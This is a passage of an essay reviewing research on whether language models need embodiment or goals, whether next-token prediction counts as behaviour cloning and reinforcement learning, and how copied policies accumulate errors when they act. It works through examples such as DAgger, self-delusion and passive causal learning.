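Some philosophers also argue for bodily needs because of an older problem in AI, the problem of relevance. A kitchen robot may have thousands of facts stored, any of which could matter when the kettle whistles, and it can't check them all. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, argue that organisms avoid this problem because they perceive the world in terms of their needs and concerns. A bacterium doesn't have to work out that sugar is relevant. Its existence is precarious because the processes that make it up sustain one another and would break down without a supply of energy. Some things are therefore good or bad for it, regardless of what an observer thinks.

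They don't insist on metabolism. A robot might acquire stable habits of sensing and moving that sustain themselves much as a metabolism does, and these habits could give it norms of its own.

If needs are what make relevance manageable, a system without needs should do badly in open-ended situations where nobody has told it what matters. This was a reasonable expectation in 2022, but it has not held up well. A language model can now work for days on loosely specified engineering tasks, which require many decisions about which files, errors and instructions matter. The model probably gets its sense of relevance from the people who wrote its training text, but in that case other people's needs were enough for competence. One can still make an argument about meaning, which is that the errors matter to the user but not to the model.

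Barandiaran and Almendros make this kind of point about agency. They use three conditions, and a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all of them:

- An agent must produce or sustain itself as an individual. The bacterium's metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. People build and maintain ChatGPT, and nothing it writes keeps it in existence.
- An agent's norms must come from its own activity. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it needs sugar to survive. ChatGPT's developers set the target that it learns to meet.
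- An agent must be the source of what it does. A hospital patient doesn't act when a nurse turns them over, even if it is good for them. ChatGPT waits for a prompt, but Barandiaran and Almendros consider this only a partial failure, since memory and tools let a model shape its own later inputs.

They conclude that a language model is not an autonomous agent, and call it a "library-that-talks". They also accept that it can easily count as an agent if having a mind consists of processing information. So their conclusion depends on taking living things as the standard, and someone who rejects that standard has no reason to accept the conclusion.

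No observable failure follows from this argument. A model could run a profitable company for a year without meeting the first two conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros do write that models don't notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them, that small errors can pile up when no human is there to catch them, and that models lag far behind people on tests of agents. They mention ARC-AGI-3 as a test that is easy for people and hard for language models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since nearly solved it, but a high score doesn't contradict them, because they had left open whether a model could behave "as if" it were an agent.

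### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) count a system as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. They think language models show that prediction doesn't require grounding, but argue that the other three do. To have a goal, a system needs something outside its symbols that makes one state better than another. To understand causes, it has to act and see what changes. To learn from experience, it needs feedback about which results were good. They argue that a digital environment with consistent rules can provide all of this, so the system doesn't need a body.

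In reply to the argument from homeostasis, Ma and Narayanan write that survival is just a difficult, long-running goal in a complicated and changing environment. Animals had to become intelligent to achieve it, but a hard enough goal in a rich enough digital world would also require intelligence. This addresses the argument about competence, but not the one from Kiverstein and colleagues, who think it matters that the goal is the organism's own. Ma and Narayanan don't think it has to be, and say that a program that only follows instructions could still be intelligent.

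They illustrate their position with an imaginary agent that operates on the internet, keeps files as its memory and writes its own tools. Somebody asks it to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, works out which pay best and does more of those. Researchers could run this as a real test. All the ideas must come from the agent, but a human helper transfers the money and gets past the checks that websites use to keep bots out. The agent therefore doesn't need a body partly because the helper has one.

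Their conclusion also depends on their definitions. They define embodiment as presence in the physical world, and they don't count a feel for how physical things behave as part of intelligence. They concede that AI will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build. That prediction now looks too cautious by their own four criteria, since agents that work on code and documents are already highly capable.

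Ma and Narayanan also concede that a system could in theory learn physical intuition from images and sound, but they think this would be very inefficient and that having a body may be the only practical way to get it. If they are right, models trained on text should do noticeably worse on questions about how things look, feel and move than on questions about code or mathematics.

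## Is next-token prediction behaviour cloning, and is that reinforcement learning?

Branwen's explanation of GPT-4 depends on a short remark at the end of *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, that next-token prediction is behaviour cloning and therefore offline reinforcement learning. If this is right, the argument that abilities develop from reward also applies to a model trained only on documents. Next-token prediction is behaviour cloning almost by definition. Behaviour cloning is offline reinforcement learning in a sense, but probably one too weak to support Branwen's explanation.

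### Text as a series of decisions

Researchers in reinforcement learning describe a task as a decision process. At each step, the learner is in some state and takes an action. It may then get a reward, and it moves to a new state according to a transition rule. For a robot, the state might be the positions of its arm and the objects on a table, and the transition rule is the laws of physics.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the prefix as the state and the next token as the action. The transition appends the token to the prefix, so the action "eat" turns "The soup is too hot to" into "The soup is too hot to eat".

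This environment is unusually simple. A robot can reach for a cup and miss, but when a model picks "eat", "eat" is always added to the text. Each state also contains its whole history, so two different prefixes can never lead to the same state. When a model talks to a user or runs a program, it also receives text that it didn't choose, but these interactions don't happen during pretraining.

### Why next-token prediction is behaviour cloning

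The training loss for one token, called the cross-entropy loss, is:

loss = −log π(recorded token | prefix)

Here π is the model's policy, so π(recorded token | prefix) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "eat" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. A probability of 0.05 would give a loss of about 3. Training adds up these losses over the corpus and adjusts the weights to lower the total.

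Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe behaviour cloning as follows. The learner gets a record of the states a demonstrator was in and the actions the demonstrator took, without any rewards. The simplest version counts how often the learner's choice differs from the recorded one. Another version uses the logarithm, which also suits a demonstrator who doesn't always do the same thing in the same state:

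loss = −log π(recorded action | state)

If we replace "state" with "prefix" and "action" with "token", this is the cross-entropy loss. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) also treats next-token prediction as this version of behaviour cloning applied to text.

A learner can earn rewards by copying a demonstrator, even if it never observes a reward. Foster and colleagues define the aim of imitation as doing about as well as the demonstrator on a reward function that the learner can't see. Suppose a cyclist stops at most amber lights because a crash would hurt. A machine that copied the cyclist perfectly would crash about as rarely, although nothing ever hurt it. This supports Branwen's view that a machine can have the benefits of a drive without the drive. But the definition also covers bad demonstrators, and the machine would copy a reckless cyclist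 just as faithfully.

### Copying rewritten as reinforcement learning

*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the best mathematical case for the second half of Branwen's remark. It shows that each training update in next-token prediction equals the update in a small reinforcement learning problem with an unusual reward.

A policy-gradient method, one of the standard kinds of reinforcement learning, lets the policy choose an action and then makes that action more likely in proportion to its reward. If the whole task consists of choosing one token, the average update is:

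RL update = sum over all tokens of π(token) × reward(token) × ∇log π(token)

The symbol ∇log π(token) is a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to raise that token's log probability fastest. The factor π(token) is there because the policy picks likely tokens more often. The update in next-token prediction has only one term:

next-token update = ∇log π(recorded token)

The two are equal if the reward is 1/π(recorded token) for the recorded token and 0 for every other token. Every term in the sum is then zero except the recorded token's, where π × 1/π is 1, which leaves ∇log π(recorded token).

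Suppose there are only three possible tokens, the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third is the recorded one. Its reward is 1/0.2, or 5, and the others get 0, so the average reward is 0.2 × 5, or 1. The model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, so we can compare how strongly each method pushes each logit up or down. Copying pushes the recorded token's logit by 1 minus that token's probability, and each other logit by 0 minus its token's probability. Reinforcement learning pushes each logit by its token's probability times the token's reward minus the average reward, with the subtraction done first.

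| Token | Probability | Reward | Push from copying | Push from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.5 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | 0.3 × (0 − 1) = −0.3 |
| Third (recorded) | 0.2 | 5 | 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 | 0.2 × (5 − 1) = +0.8 |

The reward is unusual because it depends on the probability the model gives the recorded token. It is 5 when that probability is 0.2, 2 when it is 0.5, and approaches 1 as the model becomes certain. The average reward is always exactly 1, since 0.2 × 5 and 0.5 × 2 both equal 1, so a model can't get more reward by predicting better. The method works only because training holds the reward fixed during each update and recalculates it for the next one. Li, He and colleagues (2026) therefore say in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that the gradients match but the two objectives need not.

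A more natural reward would be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, but it would produce a different model. Suppose "eat" follows some prefix 60% of the time and "serve" follows it the other 40%. A model that always outputs "eat" matches the record 60% of the time, while one that outputs "eat" with probability 0.6 and "serve" with probability 0.4 matches it only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model trained on this reward would therefore learn to stop outputting "serve". The factor of 1/π prevents this by giving a larger reward for a recorded token when the model assigns it less probability, so the model learns to copy the recorded frequencies.

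The choice of reward affects how well fine-tuning works. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derived the same identity for fine-tuning, then cancelled the factor of 1/π, which gives the natural reward. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the small mathematics model they tested, averaged 15.9% on five mathematics benchmarks before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions raised the average to 18.0%, and their version raised it to 31.6%. So the identity is useful for designing training methods, though they call their use of reinforcement learning only "a theoretical lens". Zhu and colleagues also derive a fine-tuning method from reinforcement learning, and they explicitly call it a supervised method.

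### What this reward leaves out

The reward measures whether the model's prediction matches the training text, not whether it succeeds at the task. If the text contains a pupil's homework with 7 × 8 = 54, the model is rewarded for predicting "54" and gets nothing for "56".

Unlike an agent's actions in most reinforcement learning, the model's choices in pretraining also have no effect on what it sees next, because every prefix comes from the corpus. As Li and colleagues point out, the identity doesn't change this. It averages over the model's own choices of a single token, but the model never produces the text that leads up to that choice.

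Finally, no credit passes from one step to another. A chess program can learn that giving up a knight was a good move because it won the game twenty moves later. In Wu and Wang's identity, each token is a complete episode, and the reward may depend only on the current prefix and token. A model that predicts the first line of a proof gets the same reward whether the proof succeeds or fails. (Later tokens do influence how the network processes earlier ones, because it uses those earlier computations in its later predictions. That changes how the model reads the first line, but doesn't reward it for choosing a better one.)

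### What recorded rewards would add

In offline reinforcement learning, the record includes rewards, which behaviour cloning ignores. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) defines each entry in the record as a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state.

In a simple example, ten drivers reach the same fork in the road. Eight turn left into a dead end and get a reward of 0, while two turn right, reach their destination and get a reward of 1. A policy cloned from the drivers turns right 20% of the time, so it averages 0.2, the same as they do. If it always made the more common choice, it would score 0. A method that uses the rewards learns to always turn right and scores 1. Both methods are offline, since neither learns by trying the road.

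Two drivers aren't much evidence, and they may have been lucky. Kumar and colleagues analyse a cautious kind of offline reinforcement learning that deals with this by subtracting a penalty from the estimated value of each action. The penalty is larger when the record contains few examples of that action. No offline method can learn much about a road that no driver took unless it resembles a road in the record.

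Offline reinforcement learning can also combine parts of different trips, which researchers call stitching. Suppose one driver goes from Ashford to a bridge and then into a dead end, and another goes from Burton to the same bridge and then to the goal. A method that estimates values works backwards from the goal. The road from the bridge to the goal is worth 1, so reaching the bridge is worth 1, and so is the road from Ashford to the bridge. The method can therefore find a route from Ashford to the goal, even though no driver took it. A cloned policy starting from Ashford would reach the bridge and then choose the dead end half the time.

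Stitching depends on two trips passing through the same state. In text, two different histories never lead to exactly the same state, because the state is the prefix, which contains the whole history. A language model could therefore combine parts of different documents only by treating similar prefixes alike. Networks do this routinely, but the argument about the bridge doesn't guarantee they will do it well.

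Reading the rewards doesn't always help. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the record comes from a perfect expert and the environment has no special structure, no offline method can improve much on cloning in the worst case. They find that reinforcement learning has an advantage in several situations:

- The learner starts from different states than the expert did.
- Only a few moments in the task are critical. A robot crossing a large room can take many paths but has to get through the doorway. A cloned policy tries to reproduce the expert's exact path across the room, while a method that reads rewards can settle for any path that is good enough.
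- The task is long and the data contains mistakes along with their results, so the learner can find out how to get back on course. If a task becomes 100 times longer, the worst-case shortfall in their analysis grows by a factor of about 100 for cloning but only about 10 for reinforcement learning, provided the data covers the important states.

Their experiments mostly support this. On three robot-manipulation tasks, policies cloned from an expert succeeded 15% to 33% of the time. Offline reinforcement learning succeeded 86% to 92% of the time when trained on as much data from a noisier expert, including failed attempts. When trained on the same expert data as the cloned policies, it succeeded 24% to 52% of the time, but only after careful tuning. Without tuning, it was usually no better than cloning. On a door-opening task with human demonstrations, cloning did slightly better, at 86% against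 79%.

Much human writing looks like the kind of data that favours reinforcement learning. Its quality varies a lot, and it's often clear only at the end whether a proof or plan worked. But ordinary documents don't come with a reward for each action, so pretraining can't use this advantage directly.

### Rewards through the choice of data

Rewards can still influence a cloned policy indirectly if someone uses them to select the training data. For example, removing the eight failed trips from the record makes the policy always turn right, even though the training method is the same.

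Developers do this deliberately in fine-tuning. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes agents that learn to operate computers by copying only action sequences that passed a check. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats removing failures as a kind of reward-weighted fine-tuning. In that scheme, ordinary fine-tuning is the special case in which every recorded action has a reward of +1.

This gives Branwen another way to call copying reinforcement learning, but a reward that is the same for every recorded action contains no information about which actions worked. If all ten drivers get +1, reward alone gives no basis for choosing either road. The cloned policy turns left 80% of the time because most drivers did. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, likewise classes fitting recorded actions as supervised learning, even if the robot's own policy collected them.

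Filtering is also cruder than estimating values. Suppose instead that the left road gets drivers to the goal half the time. Of the eight who turn left, four arrive, and so do both who turn right. A policy cloned from all ten drivers reaches the goal 60% of the time. If we keep only the successful trips, four of the remaining six still turn left, so the new policy turns right only a third of the time and reaches the goal about 67% of the time. A method that compares the two roads' success rates would always turn right and always reach it. In the stitching example, filtering would remove the trip from Ashford, and the cloned policy would have no example of how to leave town.

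Published text has already been through something like this filter. Mathematicians usually publish the proof that worked and leave out the failed attempts, and programmers tend to share code that runs. Pretraining on such text therefore gives a model some of the benefit of training with rewards. But people also publish what is entertaining or popular, so the filter selects for many things besides success.

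### Whose behaviour does the model copy?

The driving example treats the ten drivers as one demonstrator with a habit of turning left. A training corpus has a vast number of authors who often disagree, so it isn't obvious whose behaviour a language model clones.

*Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, accepts that models like GPT-3 result from behaviour cloning but argues that the term is misleading, because it traditionally refers to copying the skill of one operator. Conjecture thinks it is still too narrow to say that the model has copied many people and that the prompt selects one of them, because most prompts that lead to coherent text never occurred in the training data. For example, a model can write a letter in which a seventeenth-century beekeeper complains about slow broadband. The prompt also changes with every token the model adds, so it can't be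 a fixed choice of person.

Conjecture answers that the model learns the process behind all the text. The essay compares this to the laws of physics, which apply even to situations that have never occurred. In this sense, the model is a "simulator" of the characters in its text.

On this view, a model can do better than its average source. Suppose the two drivers who turned right were locals. If the prefix mentions that the driver is a local, a good next-token predictor gives "right" a high probability, and the cloned policy can score 1. The average of 0.2 applies only when the prefix doesn't help distinguish the drivers.

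Conjecture goes further and argues that such a model can outperform everyone it learned from. Its main example is the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that can learn from recorded behaviour, even random behaviour, and then do much better. But that model's training sequences include rewards, and the user asks for a high one. The best defence of Branwen's claim is probably that text, in effect, contains rewards too, because people often write down how things turned out. A next-token predictor can therefore learn which actions go with success, and a prompt that implies success can bring those actions out.

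The defence works only to the extent that the text records outcomes. It also has the same weakness as filtering, because the model learns what successful people tend to do, which isn't always what makes them successful. If the left road works half the time, two thirds of the drivers who arrived had turned left, so a model that correctly predicts what a successful driver did will still usually output "left".

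Conjecture also argues that the model has no goal of its own beyond what the training procedure measures. The model can continue a speech for a law or a speech against it, and the aims in each speech belong to its speaker.

The essay describes what an ideal predictor would learn, and its evidence comes largely from experience with GPT-3. An actual model may have learned many shortcuts instead of a general process. Post-training also pushes a chatbot towards one consistent character, so the essay's description fits a model better before post-training than after it.

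### Sutton's objection and Patel's reply

Richard Sutton thinks language models' lack of a goal is a fatal flaw. In a 2025 interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he said that language models learn what a person did in a situation, whereas an animal learns what happens when it does something. He argued that without a goal, there is no right thing for a model to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets the reward, so a learner can check what it believes. He concluded that a pretrained model can't even provide useful prior knowledge, since prior knowledge has to be a first guess at some truth.

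Patel answered that language models have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a real goal because it doesn't change the world, since the tokens arrive whatever the model predicts. Patel then compared a model to a child who tries to say a word and gets it wrong, and called next-token prediction reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. Sutton objected that a model's training data isn't experience, because once the model is in use, it has no such data to show it what it should have said.

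Patel developed the reply in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, describing imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token and the reward is proportional to how well the model predicted the true token. The identity from *Diversity or Precision?* supports treating imitation as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes. It doesn't quite support Patel's description of the reward, because the reward in the identity is largest when the model gave the recorded token a low probability.

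Patel conceded that the reward isn't "ground truth", since the model only learns what a person was likely to say. So Patel's reply doesn't refute Sutton's objection, because imitation can be described as one-token reinforcement learning even if its reward has no necessary connection with being right. Patel thinks it matters more whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth later, and argues that it obviously does, because models that solve Olympiad problems needed human text before they could begin to learn from rewards. This argument for the usefulness of pretraining can succeed even if pretraining isn't reinforcement learning.

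Sutton's claim that there is no right thing to say is too strong for much of the corpus. In a correct multiplication table, the recorded token is also the true one, and a model that learns to predict many such tables has learned something it could check. Sutton's point does hold for the training signal, which doesn't distinguish a correct table from a pupil's homework with mistakes in it. When Patel brought up mathematics, Sutton accepted that a system could have the goal of finding a proof, but said the physical world is different because one has to learn the consequences of actions there.

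Patel and Sutton also had different kinds of intelligence in mind. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* noticed that Patel was thinking of science, mathematics and engineering, while Sutton was thinking of infants. People learn a great deal of science from books, but Sutton is right that nobody gives an infant a record of the correct eye movements to copy.

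### In what sense is Branwen right?

Next-token prediction is behaviour cloning, and it is offline because the model learns from a fixed record. Its updates are also the same as those of a one-token reinforcement learning problem. This is true of any classifier trained with the same loss, including a spam filter, if we treat each email as a state and each label as an action. The matching updates are therefore not enough to show that GPT-4 learned from rewards the way an animal does, since they would show the same about the spam filter.

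Branwen's argument needs more than this. In *Reward is enough*, abilities develop because they earn reward, but in pretraining they develop because they help to predict what people wrote. Often the same ability does both. Being good at mathematics, for example, helps to predict the next line of a correct proof. But exploration never improves the predictions of a model that can't try anything out, so such a model could learn to explore only by copying the accounts of curious people.

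Branwen's conclusion could therefore be true of GPT-4 even though this argument for it fails, because the model copied people whose drives had already produced useful results. But it would also copy their common mistakes. When most writers are wrong and nothing in the preceding text distinguishes the few who are right, pretraining teaches the model to favour the majority's answer.

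## What goes wrong when a model trained by copying has to act?

A model trained by copying can go wrong even if its demonstrators never made a mistake. Suppose a machine learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane. It copies well but not perfectly, and after a minute it has drifted half a metre to the right. The driver never drifted that far, so the recordings contain no example of steering back, and the machine has to guess. A bad guess takes it further right, where the recordings are even less useful.

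Researchers call this distribution shift, because a learner that acts meets different situations from the ones it learned from. It also happens to language models. In pretraining, every prefix came from a document, but when the model writes an answer, the prefix includes the text it has already written and any mistakes in it.

### Do small errors doom long answers?

In the lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that errors of this kind doom language models. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

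P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token (e = 0.01), and errors are independent, the probability that its whole answer is correct is 37% after 100 tokens and less than 1% after 500. On his slide, LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to the news site PPC Land, he repeated in September 2025 that such models are doomed.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so the risk at each token is the same whatever came before. LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might correct itself, which the formula assumes it can't do. But a student who writes "7 × 8 = 54, no, 56" has made a slip and still reached the right answer. If e counts only the slips that the model never repairs,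 it could be far below 1%, though the formula doesn't determine its value.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They solve it for the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to a half, ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e). An error rate of 1% gives 69 steps, and 0.1% gives 693. A model that scores 99.9% instead of 99% on short questions looks only slightly better, but it could complete tasks ten times as long.

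They then tested whether the error rate is constant. They gave models a list of five-letter words with a number for each. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. This takes no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

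One reason was that errors led to more errors. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the earlier turns, the models became less accurate at turn 100, and adding more wrong totals lowered accuracy further. Larger models had the same problem. So the errors weren't independent, and in these models the dependence made accuracy worse than LeCun's formula implies.

Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem and could also do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly. R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100.

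### How one mistake becomes many

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out a worst case for copying in 2010, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the demonstrator encounters. Over a task of T steps, it may make as many as T²ε mistakes on average, because the chance of a first mistake is at most Tε and that mistake may lead to mistakes on up to T steps.

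In a simple example, the correct sequence is 100 zeros, and the learner repeats the previous symbol but flips it 1% of the time. In training, the previous symbol is always a correct zero, so the learner makes about one mistake per 100 symbols. When it generates the sequence on its own, it copies its own output, so after a flip it repeats the wrong symbol until another flip corrects it. It makes about 29 mistakes on average over the 100 symbols, which agrees with a formula that Ross and colleagues quote for sequence prediction.

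Their remedy is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner trains on the record.
2. The learner performs the task.
3. The demonstrator looks at the situations the learner got into and labels each one with the right action.
4. The learner trains again on all the records so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

The drifting car now gets the example it lacked, because the driver labels its position near the edge of the lane with "steer left".

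With DAgger, the extra cost of the learner's mistakes grows roughly as uTε. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If the demonstrator can get back on course in a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If a wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

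This remedy isn't available in pretraining, because the people who wrote the corpus would have to read the model's half-finished sentences and say how they would have continued them.

### Does the cost have to grow so fast?

Foster and colleagues found that copying can do much better than the worst case suggests. They assume that the learner trains with the logarithmic loss, the one language models use, on n complete demonstrations. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

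shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

The shortfall is how much less reward the learner gets than the demonstrator. R is the largest possible total reward, and N is the number of policies the learner chooses from. The length of the task does not appear in the formula. If the task gives up to one point per step, R grows with the length, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the length instead of its square. If the task gives a single point at the end, a longer task need not increase the shortfall.

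Their proof is based on the first moment when the learner and the demonstrator would choose differently. Until then they pass through the same states, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. After a disagreement, the learner can lose at most the whole reward, R. Its expected shortfall is therefore at most R times the chance of any disagreement, and training on a larger number of complete demonstrations lowers that chance, however long each demonstration is.

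The result requires a learner that can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly and that uses the same weights at every step, as language models do, so that what it learns from step 5 helps at step 500. If it had to learn a separate policy for each step, N would grow with the length, and the error could again grow quadratically with length. When both conditions hold, no interactive method, including DAgger, can do better on every problem.

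DAgger can still do much better on particular problems. Foster and colleagues built a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger needs only a few attempts because it can learn the correction, while a learner that only copies has to learn the hard first step.

Human writers are not deterministic, since the same author might end a sentence in several ways, and a corpus has many authors. With demonstrators like these, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Suppose a task gives up to one point per step and the shortfall must stay below a fixed number of points. If the task becomes ten times longer, the learner needs about ten times as many demonstrations from a deterministic demonstrator, but it may need a hundred times as many from a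 random one. Labels from the demonstrator don't remove this worst case either. The number of demonstrations needed grows linearly with task length again if no single action can change the expected total by more than a fixed amount, which roughly means that mistakes can be repaired.

Foster and colleagues trained networks to copy a simulated walking figure and an agent playing the Atari game *Beamrider*. They lengthened the tasks from 50 steps to 500 and rescaled the rewards so the totals stayed comparable. As the tasks got longer, the shortfall hardly changed in the walking task, shrank slightly in *Beamrider*, and grew a little in a simple driving game.

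The test closest to language went less well. A small version of GPT-2 learned to close nested brackets in the right order by copying another network, but its shortfall grew as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task getting harder, since longer strings require a more complex policy. The weights of the network it copied also grew with string length, which supports this explanation.

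The networks in these experiments had the same architecture as their demonstrators, and in the walking and Atari tests the demonstrator always took its preferred action. The experiments therefore confirm the theory under its own conditions, which a model trained on human text doesn't meet. Foster and colleagues expect copying to be unstable in some practical cases their theory doesn't capture.

### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

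Enough demonstrations can make it rare for the car to drift. But *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that more demonstrations can't fix, which occurs when the demonstrator knew something the learner can't see.

In a version of their example, there is a prize behind one of two doors and a frog behind the other, with equal probability. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens the right door. The learner watches many rounds without this knowledge. When it sees the demonstrator open the left door, it can work out where the prize is:

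P(prize left | demonstrator opened left) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The learner is right to be certain, because the demonstrator would have opened the other door if the prize had been there.

Now the learner has to play. It has no information about where the prize is, so it copies the demonstrator's overall habits and opens each door half the time. If it opens the left one, its record of the game contains "left", as if the demonstrator had chosen, and in every training game that choice meant the prize was on the left. The learner then predicts with certainty that the prize is on the left, but it is right only half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

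The correct inference treats the learner's own choice as an intervention, an action from outside that carries no information about where the prize is:

P(prize left | learner opened left) = ½

A learner can learn about the world from the results of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them.

The results may not be enough to correct the delusion. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. If a deluded copier pulls arm 3, it treats its own pull as evidence that arm 3 is the best, and the odds of arm 3 against any other arm rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1, or 6. If the arm then doesn't pay, the odds fall by only a factor of 3, which leaves them twice as high as before the pull.

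In two of the three published runs, the deluded copier settled on a wrong arm. In one, it pulled the same bad arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. When the copier treated its own pulls as interventions, it mostly settled on the best arm in all three runs.

Ortega and colleagues argue that language models can delude themselves in the same way. In their invented example, a fast-food chatbot says the menu is cheeseburgers. The customer replies that it is tacos, and the chatbot accepts the correction, but it says cheeseburgers again when the customer asks once more.

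This may help to explain why language models state false things with confidence. People who write "The bridge opened in 1932" have usually looked it up. A model may give 1932 a probability of only 0.2 and still output it. The text then looks like the work of someone who knew the date, so the model may predict that details of the opening ceremony come next. Ortega and colleagues relied on theory and small simulations, and did not measure how much this contributes to false statements in real models.

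Sinha and colleagues' running totals fit the pattern. Someone who has got several sums wrong will probably get the next one wrong too, so a good predictor of human text should assign a higher probability to an error when earlier sums are wrong. If a model's own errors affect its predictions in the same way as a human author's would, it will make more of them.

More data doesn't help, because the records don't include what the demonstrator knew. Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy similar to DAgger. The learner acts, and a demonstrator who knows the answer then shows what they would have done. These corrections show that the learner's own choices are often wrong, so it learns to stop treating them as evidence. This method needs a demonstrator available during training, and Ortega and colleagues considered doing the same from fixed records an open problem.

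The delusion is small when the learner has the information the demonstrator had. If the prompt contains a reliable article about the bridge, the model doesn't need to guess the date. Search tools should therefore reduce this kind of error, at least when they find the right page.

### Can a passive learner find out what causes what?

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for daily sessions in a kind of carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things. The walkers later put out their paws for an approaching surface and avoided an apparent drop, but the passengers did neither until they had spent time moving around freely in the light.

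The experiment is good evidence that kittens need to move in order to coordinate their movements with what they see. It is weaker evidence about learning from text, because the passengers saw the scene change but had no description of what the walkers did to change it, while documents often describe what somebody did and what happened next.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system that only fits observed data can learn associations but not causes. A log of barometer readings and storms shows that low readings and storms go together, but not whether pushing the needle down would cause a storm. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that such data may also include records of experiments. If somebody pushed the needle and wrote down that the sky stayed clear, a reader can learn from the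 experiment without repeating it.

They asked whether a learner could also learn to experiment. In their first test, five variables, A to E, influenced one another through links that changed in every episode. An expert set each variable in turn and watched the effects. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used what it had found to choose the best action. The learner trained only by behaviour cloning on records of the expert's actions.

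In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test, where the learner could act for itself, D had the strongest influence on E. The learner ran the experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the best possible reward, which it could not have done if it had only memorised which variables affect which. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than those of simpler rules, such as repeating the experiment that had given the highest value or relying on correlations.

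A second test had ten variables and a cue showing which five mattered. The learner experimented only on those five, even when that combination had never appeared in training.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained by next-token prediction with no fine-tuning, which makes it an unusually good test of what pretraining alone can do. In a text game, the model had to change objects and observe the results to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object would earn a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three properties ever mattered. Chinchilla could solve new games where the third property mattered, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

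Copying worked here because the expert in these records started out ignorant and found the answer by experimenting, so anyone who copied its experiments would get the same information. It failed with the two doors because the demonstrator already knew the answer. Copying an expert is much safer when the record includes how the expert found out. Laboratory notebooks and debugging logs often include this, but polished textbooks often don't.

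The experiments were small, with few possible actions and loop-free networks of causes that had only a handful of variables. The learner had unlimited records from a nearly perfect expert. It also needed to act during the test, because watching alone did not reveal the new links. The researchers chose Chinchilla's examples by searching for ones that worked well on the two familiar properties. They don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect models that also train on their own interactions to be more robust.

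### What long tasks show about runaway error

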